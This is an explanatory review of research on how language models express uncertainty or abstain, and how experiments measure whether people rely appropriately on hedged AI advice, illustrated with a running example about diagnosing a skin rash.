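# Hedged answers, abstention and human reliance on AI

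## What an AI can say when it is unsure

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer almost any question, including those on which it is unreliable. Its wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones, so the writing does little to help readers tell them apart. The model can also decline to answer, or answer while expressing doubt. Developers have favoured the last option for some time. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, published in May 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours the company wanted from its models. Researchers run experiments to test whether these expressions of doubt help readers make good decisions.

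The research grew out of older work in several fields. Engineers and psychologists studied why people using autopilots and factory controllers follow failing machines and ignore working ones, and Lee and See brought those studies together in *Trust in automation* (2004). The idea of a machine that declines to answer comes from pattern recognition, where Chow proposed in 1970 that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should make no prediction when it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) applies this "reject option" to language models. Psychologists have compared verbal and numerical statements of probability since at least the 1980s.

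### One question, six replies

Suppose someone asks a model, "A red, itchy ring has appeared on my forearm. What is it?", and the model's best answer is ringworm, a fungal infection of the skin. The invented replies below cover most of the ways it could respond.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | "It is ringworm. Use an antifungal cream." |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but it is probably ringworm. An antifungal cream may help." |
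| Percentage | "Ringworm (confidence: 60%)." |
| Candidate list | "Ringworm, discoid eczema or an early Lyme disease rash." |
| Answer with doubtful parts marked | "This is ringworm **[doubtful]**. Ringworm is a fungal infection, and antifungal cream normally clears it." |
| Abstention | "I can't tell from this description what the rash is." |

The distinction matters because the treatments differ. Steroid cream, the usual treatment for eczema, can make ringworm worse, and Lyme disease needs antibiotics. Someone who gets the plain answer will probably buy the antifungal cream and wait.

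A hedge is wording that gives an answer but signals doubt about it, such as "somewhat" or "possibly" (*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, 2026). The hedged reply about the rash keeps the best guess and adds a warning, but doesn't make clear how strong the doubt is. A percentage shows how strong it is, if the number is reliable. Designers can also use category labels (such as "medium confidence") or natural language, which *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) lists alongside percentages, or graphical displays, which Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *U-Lens*.

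The candidate list, the marked answer and a range of dates or doses are all partial answers, meaning responses that commit to less than a full answer. Unlike the percentage, the list names Lyme disease, which gives the person a reason to think back to a walk in long grass. The marks show which part of an answer is uncertain. In the example, that is the diagnosis and not the general fact about antifungal cream. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants described marks on single words as an "attention guide" to what they should check.

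An AI that declines to answer a medical question gives the person a clear reason to see a doctor, but it also withholds a guess that might well have been right.

### Declining for lack of knowledge, and refusing for harm

A reply such as "I can't help with that" may mean that the model lacks a reliable answer, or that its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, group the reasons for not answering by whether they come from the query, the model's knowledge, or human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, give an example of each. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about a book that does not exist, so the model cannot know its author. A request for a tutorial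 on picking a front-door lock can be answered, but the answer could help a burglar. In the small models that Itai and colleagues examined, the internal patterns behind the three kinds of abstention partly overlap.

For the person asking, though, refusing because an answer could be harmful is different from abstaining because the model is unsure. The first doesn't show whether the model's answer would have been correct, and only uncertainty about what is true is relevant to the question about the rash. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also treats the two problems separately. It describes expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from a model's errors, and calls for refusal or a safe alternative reply to certain harmful instructions.

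Researchers use the word "abstention" loosely. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built from more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, counts any reply that avoids a definitive answer, including an expression of uncertainty or a request for clarification. Wen and colleagues recognise a "partial abstention", such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Under definitions this wide, much of the table above would count as abstention. A narrower definition is more useful for studying decisions. In this sense, a system abstains when it gives no answer, and says so, because it rates its answer as too unreliable. "Probably ringworm" gives a person something to act on, unlike "I can't tell", so a study that pools the two kinds of reply can't compare them.

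In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

### Two ways for doubt to be accurate

The doubt an AI expresses can match how likely its answer is to be wrong, or it can match how uncertain the model itself is. It can match one without the other more easily than one might expect.

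Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model labels 100 answers "70% confident" and 70 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are correct, it is overconfident. Because calibration describes a set of answers, it can't show whether any single answer, such as one about a particular rash, is correct.

Faithful uncertainty is the match with the model: agreement between the doubt a model expresses and its own internal uncertainty, whatever its accuracy. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this into a score. They estimate the internal side by asking again. For each answer they draw 20 more from the same model and count how many contradict the first:

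confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ 20)

If 8 of the 20 sampled answers name a disease other than ringworm, confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. Answers that differ only in detail, such as "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" for Barack Obama's birthplace, do not lower it. Besides repeated sampling, Mei and colleagues list methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to individual words, the confidence it reports when asked, and measurements of its internal workings.

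Next comes the wording. Yona and colleagues define its "decisiveness" as the probability a reader would give the claim, judging by the reply alone. For a reply that makes a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

and for a longer reply they average the gap over the claims. A flat "It is ringworm" has a decisiveness close to 1, so with a confidence of 0.6 it scores about 0.6. If readers take "It is probably ringworm" to mean 60%, the hedged version scores a perfect 1.

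Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It gives the same answer every time a question is repeated, and it states every answer without hedging. Its wording matches its internal state, so it is perfectly faithful. It is also badly calibrated, because it conveys near certainty but is wrong 40 times. Yona and colleagues describe how this could happen when a model trained on conspiracy forums, for example, may absorb a falsehood and repeat it every time.

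The second model attaches "60% confident" to every answer. On 50 of the questions, it gives the same answer every time and is right. On the other 50, four in five of its repeated answers contradict the one it gave, and it gets only 10 right. The label is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 answers are correct. But the model's internal confidence is 1.0 on the first half and 0.2 on the second, so the label is off by 0.4 every time and faithfulness is only 0.6. Worse, the reader sees the same number on the questions it gets right and the ones it mostly gets wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) also uses a constant 0.6 to show that such a score has no discrimination, meaning it cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones.

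In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the more attainable goal. A developer can check whether a model's wording matches how consistently it answers without knowing which answers are true, and the model can then hedge instead of either answering flatly or abstaining. That seems right as engineering. But the person with the rash wants to know about the rash, and faithful doubt helps them only to the extent that the model is less consistent when it is wrong. Yona and colleagues accept that confident mistakes would remain.

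### Trust, reliance and how to observe them

A reader's trust in an AI is different from their reliance on it. As Lee and See write, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help one achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, and they measure reliance by watching what people do with the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) keeps the distinction, describing trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as whether people act on what they are told.

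Trust influences whether people rely on a system but does not determine it. Lee and See describe how an operator may trust an automatic system but lack the time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe the reverse case, in which people have a low opinion of a system but have to use it. So if users say in a survey that they trust a chatbot more when it hedges, that is weak evidence that they make better decisions with it.

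Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See, who use the older terms "misuse" and "disuse", describe examples of both. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* left the cruise ship under the control of a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Someone who treats a Lyme rash with antifungal cream because a chatbot diagnosed ringworm has overrelied on the chatbot, while someone who ignores its correct diagnosis of ringworm and uses steroid cream has underrelied on it.

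Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Definitions vary, and *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that Lee and See never defined the phrase, though it appears in their paper's subtitle. The definition above requires selectivity. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right nine times in ten will do well on average and never underrely, but will also accept all of its mistakes.

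To observe any of this, most researchers borrow a set-up from the psychology of advice. In a judge–advisor design, as *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) explains, an advisor gives advice and a judge takes responsibility for the final decision. The experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is a typical version with AI as the advisor:

1. The participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them, and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale.
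2. The participant sees the AI's prediction with an explanation in words.
3. The participant makes a final prediction and rates their confidence again.

Studies collect a first answer, before participants see the AI's advice, to separate influence from coincidence. A participant who already thought "ringworm" and still thinks so after reading the AI's "ringworm" may have ignored the advice. For that reason *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only over cases in which the human and the AI recommend different things. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed had people answer first and then see the advice. This makes the studies somewhat less realistic, because few people write down their own diagnosis before they ask a chatbot, and committing to one may change how they weigh the reply.

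### From the model's confidence to the person's decision

A model's confidence affects what a person does through four steps, and any of them can go wrong. The model has some level of confidence, it expresses that confidence, the person interprets the expression, and the person acts, for example by putting cream on their arm.

An AI can't reliably signal its errors when its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. For example, a model asked about the same rash 20 times may answer "ringworm" every time when the rash is Lyme disease. Better wording can't fix this, because the model has no internal uncertainty to express.

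In the second case, the model is unsure but its reply doesn't show it. Eight of the 20 answers disagree, and the reply still reads "It is ringworm." *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common. Repeating a query can produce conflicting answers, yet the replies are mostly unhedged. The opposite failure is adding a routine disclaimer to an answer that the model gives every time it is asked.

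Interpretation fails when the reader infers a different degree of doubt from the one the model had. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that "I believe the answer is apple" can reasonably be read as either 30% or 70% confidence. This also makes the faithfulness score less reliable, since decisiveness depends on how a reader interprets the words. If readers differ that much, a hedge that is faithful for one reader will mislead another.

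The last step, acting on the uncertainty, can fail even when the reader has understood it. A person may know that a diagnosis is doubtful and still buy antifungal cream because the pharmacy is close and the doctor is booked up. Or they may not know what to do with the doubt. Mei and colleagues write that "seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that, at this step, people do not distinguish correct from incorrect AI advice well enough and, on the whole, rely on it too little.

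Faults in different links can also offset one another. A reader who discounts everything an overconfident model produces may still reach a sensible decision, and could be worse off if a developer corrected only the model's wording. Evidence about one link therefore does not carry over to the others. A test of whether a model's hedges match its errors does not measure how readers respond to them. If researchers write the hedges for an experiment on readers, the results do not show whether a model's own hedges reflect its actual uncertainty.

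## How appropriate reliance is measured

For each question in a judge–advisor experiment, researchers know the person's first and final answers, the AI's advice and the correct answer. They combine these into several measures, and a hedge can look helpful on one and harmful on another. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a rate of overreliance and 8 a rate of underreliance. If a study reports only overreliance, any hedge that makes people rely less on the AI will look like a success.

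### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

This includes coincidences. If a person and an AI each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of the questions before the person sees any advice. The switch rate leaves those cases out. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it over the questions on which the person and the AI first disagreed:

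switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements

If someone first thinks a rash is eczema, then switches to ringworm after reading the AI's answer, the switch rate goes up whether or not the rash is ringworm. Both rates measure how much people rely on the AI, but not whether that reliance is appropriate.

For numerical estimates, psychologists use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

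Suppose someone expects a rash to clear in 10 days, the AI predicts 20, and the person settles on 13. They have moved 3 days out of a possible 10, so the weight is 0.3. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that this is also the typical average in judge–advisor studies. It cites a warning from Soll and Larrick about such averages, since a mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way, or from three people in ten adopting the advice outright while the rest ignore it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had predicted 11 days and the person had still settled on 13, the weight would be 3.

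In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with more than 17,000 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Weight of advice therefore reflects how much people respond to cues about quality. But its formula doesn't include the correct answer, so moving 30% of the way towards a bad estimate scores the same as moving 30% towards a good one.

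### Accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced two ratios that take correctness into account. Both use only the questions on which the person and the AI initially disagree.

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times people switch to right advice ÷ times they start wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times people keep their right answer ÷ times they start right and the AI is wrong

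A perfectly selective person scores 1 on both. A low RAIR means underreliance, and a low RSR means overreliance.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. Without the highlighting, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. With it, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR was 69%, though the difference in RSR could easily be chance.

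An RSR of 72% means that people gave in to wrong advice 28% of the time. They accepted right advice only 30% of the time, so they were mostly sticking to their first answers. The figures therefore don't support Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation that people could recognise wrong advice. If someone switches answers on yes-or-no questions without regard to whether the advice is right, their RSR and their rate of accepting right advice add up to 1, however often they switch. In this experiment the sum was 1.01 without the highlighting and 1.08 with it, so even the group with highlighting had only a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong.

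Reporting only RAIR or only RSR is risky because the two ratios can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on the case's features, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios also exclude cases where the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer, because there is no initial disagreement. Suppose a person thinks their rash is ringworm and the AI agrees, but it is actually Lyme disease. The older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the "traditional" view, counts this as overreliance. A hedge might be especially useful here because it could give the person a reason to doubt an answer they already believed, but neither ratio would measure that effect.

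### Sensitivity and criterion

A person may follow less advice because they have become better at spotting errors, or simply because they have become more cautious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who check an AI's output. *Beyond AI advice* adapts the idea to advice. The hit rate H is the share of right advice that people follow, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that they follow. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

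sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The value of c is negative when they lean towards accepting advice and positive when they lean towards rejecting it.

*Beyond AI advice* pooled ten datasets, including ones on skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were weak at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they were cautious about adopting the AI's answer.

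The formulas assume that the evidence for right advice and for wrong advice is equally spread out, and they don't work when a rate is 0% or 100%, which happens often if each participant sees only a few wrong answers. H and F are also much higher when calculated over all questions, which include the easy agreements, than over initial disagreements alone, so figures from the two kinds of study aren't comparable.

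### The same hedge with a better AI

The share of right answers among the AI's advice also affects the result. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with an AI's help, and follow 90% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. Rejecting a wrong "yes" leaves the correct "no", so:

final accuracy = AI accuracy × H + (1 − AI accuracy) × (1 − F)

If the AI is right half the time, final accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. The table compares this with two hypothetical hedges. One reduces how often people follow advice, whether right or wrong, by 10 percentage points. The other reduces only how often they follow wrong advice, by 20 points.

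| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Final accuracy, AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 90% | 70% | 60% | 78% |
| Hedge lowers both | 80% | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Hedge lowers wrong only | 90% | 50% | 70% | 82% |

The hedge that lowers reliance on both right and wrong answers cuts overreliance by 10 points. It doesn't change people's accuracy with the weaker AI, but lowers it by 6 points with the better AI. The better AI answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, so the hedge makes people reject 80 more right answers and only 20 more wrong ones. The selective hedge improves accuracy with both AIs, and with the better AI it is the only condition in which people are more accurate than the AI alone.

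A hedge that makes people more cautious without changing their sensitivity can raise their accuracy with a weaker AI and lower it with a better one. The people in the first row have a d′ of 0.76. If they keep that sensitivity but become cautious enough to follow only 80% of right advice, they will follow about 53% of wrong advice. Their accuracy rises from 60% to 63% with the weaker AI and falls from 78% to 73% with the better one. Two laboratories using different AIs could therefore observe the same rates of following advice and reach opposite conclusions about hedging.

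*Beyond AI advice* shows the same trade-off in practice. It compares ordinary advice-taking with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people who received its advice directly. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 53% and 20%. The procedure therefore scores much worse on overreliance, but it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, largely because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

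Lower overreliance therefore does not always mean better reliance, and the share of wrong AI answers in a study can determine its result. However, accuracy weights all mistakes equally. If accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the hedge that lowers both rates is worthwhile even with the better AI.

### Why many experimenters fix AI accuracy at 50%

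The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but the advice participants saw was right half the time because Schemmer and colleagues chose equal numbers of reviews that the AI had classified correctly and incorrectly.

Showing participants equal numbers of correct and incorrect AI verdicts gives researchers enough of each to measure how people respond to both. At the AI's natural accuracy, a participant judging 16 reviews would see only about two incorrect verdicts. Relative self-reliance (RSR) includes only the incorrect verdicts on reviews that the participant first judged correctly, which leaves about one per participant.

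It also stops people from gaining by blind obedience. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that if people cannot tell right advice from wrong, and follow a share A of it, then on yes-or-no questions:

final accuracy = A × AI accuracy + (1 − A) × (1 − AI accuracy)

One measure of appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people follow the AI's advice when it is right or reject it when it is wrong. Suppose people follow right and wrong advice equally often. If the AI is right half the time, they score 50% however often they follow it. If the AI is right more than half the time, their score rises the more they follow it, so anything that makes people follow advice more often appears to improve their decisions, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

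The drawback is that few people would choose to consult an AI that does no better than chance. In the hotel-review experiment, participants without the highlighting were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice, so the AI seemed slightly harmful. *Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for recalculating accuracy with advice. If people kept the same RAIR and RSR, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, advice at the AI's true 86% accuracy would have raised their accuracy to about 65%.

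That recalculation assumes that people treat accurate and inaccurate AIs the same way, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to follow highly accurate systems too much and less accurate ones too little. The best design may also depend on the AI's performance. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that offered analysis instead of a recommendation reduced both overreliance and underreliance when its performance was low, but not when it was high.

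People have little room for general caution with very accurate systems. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that with an AI that is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice is certain to do worse than the AI alone. If a hedge pushes people below that level, they will do worse even if they reject every piece of wrong advice.

### Separating too much reliance from badly placed reliance

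*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo and colleagues, starts from a contradiction in earlier research. People with an AI's help often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they rely on it too little, yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same cases and knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right.

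Suppose that in 100 cases a person and an AI disagree about whether a rash is ringworm, so exactly one of them is right each time. Fifty cases come with a sharp photograph, and the AI is right in 45 of them. The other fifty come with a blurred photograph, and the AI is right in only 15. The person follows the AI in 70 cases, 40 sharp and 30 blurred. Within each group, the AI is right at the same rate whether or not the person follows it.

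| Decision-maker | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI (always trusting the person would give 40) | 60 |
| Rational, choosing case by case | 80 |
| Rational, but obliged to follow the AI 70 times | 72 |
| The actual person, following the AI 70 times | 60 |

The rational decision-maker follows the AI on the sharp photographs and the person on the blurred ones, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 right answers. The baseline is 60, the best result available without looking at individual cases. Combining the AI's and the person's answers can therefore add at most 20 right answers, and Guo and colleagues use this difference as their unit of measurement.

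reliance loss = (80 − 72) ÷ 20 = 0.4

discrimination loss = (72 − 60) ÷ 20 = 0.6

This person lost 8 answers by following the AI 70 times when the ideal was 50 (reliance loss) and 12 by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). A hedge that only made them more cautious about every photograph could recover at most the 8. To recover the other 12, a hedge would have to help them pick out the blurred photographs.

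Both losses are measured in units of payoff, so a mistake adds little to either one when the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right. Researchers can also weight some errors more heavily than others.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from Bansal and colleagues, who had found that explanations did not improve people's answers to questions from a law-school admission test, and suspected overreliance. People did follow the AI more than the rational decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it, so general warnings to be careful would have done little to help them.

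It is difficult to estimate what a rational person could have known. When every question is a different piece of text, the data contain no repeated cases that would show how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues' main analysis in effect gives the rational decision-maker hindsight, so some of the discrimination loss may come from errors that nobody could have foreseen. They reached the same conclusions with a less demanding benchmark that groups similar cases. The finding that discrimination is the larger problem is therefore more secure than any estimate of the size of the discrimination loss.

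### When the measures disagree

Questionnaires, agreement and final accuracy measure different things, so they often give different results for the same design. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even with a perfect correlation, it would have predicted only how much advice people followed, not whether that advice was right. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was almost identical with and without the highlighted words (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), although people who saw the highlighting accepted more correct advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which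 people found an AI search tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

People can agree with an AI more often without becoming more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions. Much of the increase was on questions where the prediction was wrong, and accuracy barely changed.

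A combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead too, because it can rise without any improvement in people's judgement. If most of an AI's advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong, will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that they affected people's responses to right and wrong advice differently.

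Final accuracy matters most to the person making the decision, but very different behaviour can produce the same accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that when an AI is right 70% of the time, people who end up 70% accurate may have followed anywhere from 40% to 100% of its advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested four versions of AI support on a visual reasoning task. People were right 24.6% of the time alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time with support, with no reliable difference in accuracy between the versions. Yet they recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors when they saw its predicted probabilities, and from only 16.2% when they read its explanations. That gap just missed statistical significance, so it may not be real, but it would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

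Outside the laboratory, researchers usually lack the data for any of these comparisons. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 replies that chatbot users gave to claims or recommendations they could have checked. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The transcripts do not show whether those users were right to do so, and rarely show what any user then decided.

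## When a hedged answer is worth more than an abstention

A hedged answer gives the reader a guess that they would not get from an abstention. A perfectly rational reader who understood the hedge would never be worse off for seeing the guess, because they could ignore it and do whatever they would have done after an abstention. The case for abstention therefore rests on how real hedges and readers fall short of this ideal.

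### Chow's rule

Chow's reject option comes with a rule for when to use it. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs L, and an abstention costs C, which covers the trouble of finding out some other way. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Abstaining costs C whatever the truth is. The system should therefore abstain when:

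(1 − p) × L > C, which means 1 − p > C ÷ L

If a wrong diagnosis does ten times as much harm as no diagnosis, the system should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 10%. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer and a blank both score nothing, so the system should always guess.

The same reasoning works with points. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told language models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose 1, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is more than 0.4 only if p is above 70%.

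Chow's rule works only if the system's estimate of p is accurate. Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions about obscure facts, with a prompt that stated their payoffs, asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. If the model had followed the rule with accurate confidence, more than 70% of its answers would have been right. It answered 56% of the questions and got 64.5% of those right. This was still a large improvement on the plain prompt, where it answered almost every question and was right less than half the time.

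### The cost–loss rule

Chow's rule determines when a system should answer. The cost–loss rule, which meteorologists use to work out what a forecast is worth, determines when a person should act on what they have heard. A precaution costs C. Without it, a bad event with probability p causes a loss L, so the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worthwhile when:

p > C ÷ L

This is the same inequality as Chow's, with abstention as the precaution and a wrong answer as the bad event, except that each person has their own C and L.

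Suppose seeing a doctor would cost someone with a red ring on their arm $100 in fees and lost time, and they put the harm from untreated Lyme disease at $5,000. They should go if the chance of Lyme disease is above 2%. Someone who lives far from a clinic and would spend $1,000 should go only if the chance is above 20%. If the AI replies that the rash is probably ringworm but has a 10% chance of being Lyme disease, the first person should go and the second should wait and watch the rash. Neither could work this out from "I can't tell". An AI with a single built-in threshold for answering would in effect make the choice for both of them.

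Under this rule, an accurate statement of uncertainty can also leave out what the reader needs to decide. "Ringworm (confidence: 60%)" leaves 40% for everything else, but the decision to see a doctor depends on how much of that 40% is Lyme disease.

### A grading rule that makes guessing unprofitable

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this trains models to guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. On an ordinary test, even a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher than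 the one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will therefore favour the model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. The expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t shows that this is positive when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t. Expanding both sides and cancelling the p × t term leaves p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above the target.

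| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 points |
| 50% | 1 point |
| 75% | 3 points |
| 90% | 9 points |

Kalai and colleagues reverse Chow's rule by starting from the threshold and deriving the penalty, rather than starting from the costs and deriving the threshold. If the question states the target, one model could, in principle, be cautious about drug doses and freer with film trivia. Training a model to do this is difficult. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues did not get a model to behave differently at different targets.

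The grading scheme has no separate score for hedged answers. If the date is wrong, "I think it's 3 July, but I'm not sure" loses as many points as "3 July", although the hedged answer is less likely to mislead anyone. Training a model on these scores can teach it when to answer, but doesn't reward it for expressing doubt when it is unsure.

### An expert and a novice

How much an abstention hurts someone depends largely on what they can do without the AI. Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases. It gets 57 of the 60 clear cases right (95%) and 22 of the 40 unclear ones (55%). An expert working alone is right 65% of the time, and a novice 40%. Both follow the AI on the clear cases. The table shows how many of the 100 cases each gets right, depending on what the AI does with the unclear ones.

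| What happens in the 40 unclear cases | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI abstains and the person decides alone | 83 | 73 |
| The AI gives calibrated hedged answers and the person uses them well | 83 | 79 |
| The AI gives the same hedged answers and the person follows 80% of them | 79.8 | 77.8 |

After an abstention, the expert gets 26 of the 40 right and the novice gets 16. A sensible expert ignores the hedged answers, because 55% is lower than their own 65%, and still gets 26 right. A sensible novice follows them and gets 22 right, a gain of 6.

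Chow's rule gives the same result. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an abstention is worth the person's accuracy when working alone. The AI should therefore answer the novice whenever its confidence is above 40%, and the expert only when it is above 65%. No single threshold suits both, but a hedged answer lets each person apply their own.

In the third row, the expert follows 32 of the hedged answers and gets 17.6 right, then decides the other 8 alone and gets 5.2 right. With the clear cases, the total is 79.8, which is 3.2 fewer than if the AI had abstained. On average, following a hedged answer lowers the expert's number of right answers by 0.1 and raises the novice's by 0.15. If experts and novices follow hedged answers equally often, hedging yields more right answers overall than abstention only when fewer than 60% of the users are experts.

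Most importantly, these figures assume that abstention doesn't change people's unaided accuracy, so the expert is still right 65% of the time after the AI declines to answer. An abstention could instead make people more careful or less confident, and experiments with real abstentions test for this. The example also assumes that the expert does equally well on clear and unclear cases, but cases that are hard for an AI may be hard for people too. If the expert's accuracy on the 40 unclear cases fell to 50%, they would get 77 right overall after abstentions and 79 by following the hedged answers. Finally, the example assumes that the AI hedges on exactly the right 40 cases, that people who make good use of the hedges know their own accuracy, and that every mistake is equally serious.

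It is also pessimistic to assume that people follow 80% of hedged answers regardless of their quality. In *Beyond AI advice*, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. If people switched at those rates in the unclear cases, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the expert would get about 83.3 right and the novice about 76. The hedged answers would then do the expert no harm and give the novice half of the possible benefit. But those rates come from advice in general, and hedging may change them.

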